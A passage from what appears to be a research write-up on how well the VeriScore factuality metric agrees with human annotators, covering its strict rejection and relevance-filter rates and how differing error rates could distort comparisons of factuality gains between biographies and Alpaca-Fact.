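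The two annotators agreed about support on 78% of claims. Where they agreed, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time. They agreed with 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so VeriScore probably understates precision. If those rates held for all biography claims, the untrained Llama's precision would be about 57% instead of 35%. This estimate is rough because the sample deliberately included more irrelevant claims than usual and the rates exclude claims on which the annotators disagreed.

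The relevance filter was too strict in the same way. The annotators agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. Padding therefore probably accounts for only part of the 11 to 15 point drop that the filter caused on Alpaca-Fact.

Comparing gains on biographies and Alpaca-Fact requires a separate error rate for each, which the published audit doesn't give. Suppose VeriScore recognized 90% of supported claims in biographies but only 60% in answers to open questions, and never accepted a false one. A true gain of ten points on each would appear as nine points and six, so transfer would look a third weaker than it was. The share of gain retained largely avoids this problem because its scores all come from the same test, so a constant rate of missed claims cancels out. It can still be misleading if the two trained models pad their answers to different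 degrees.
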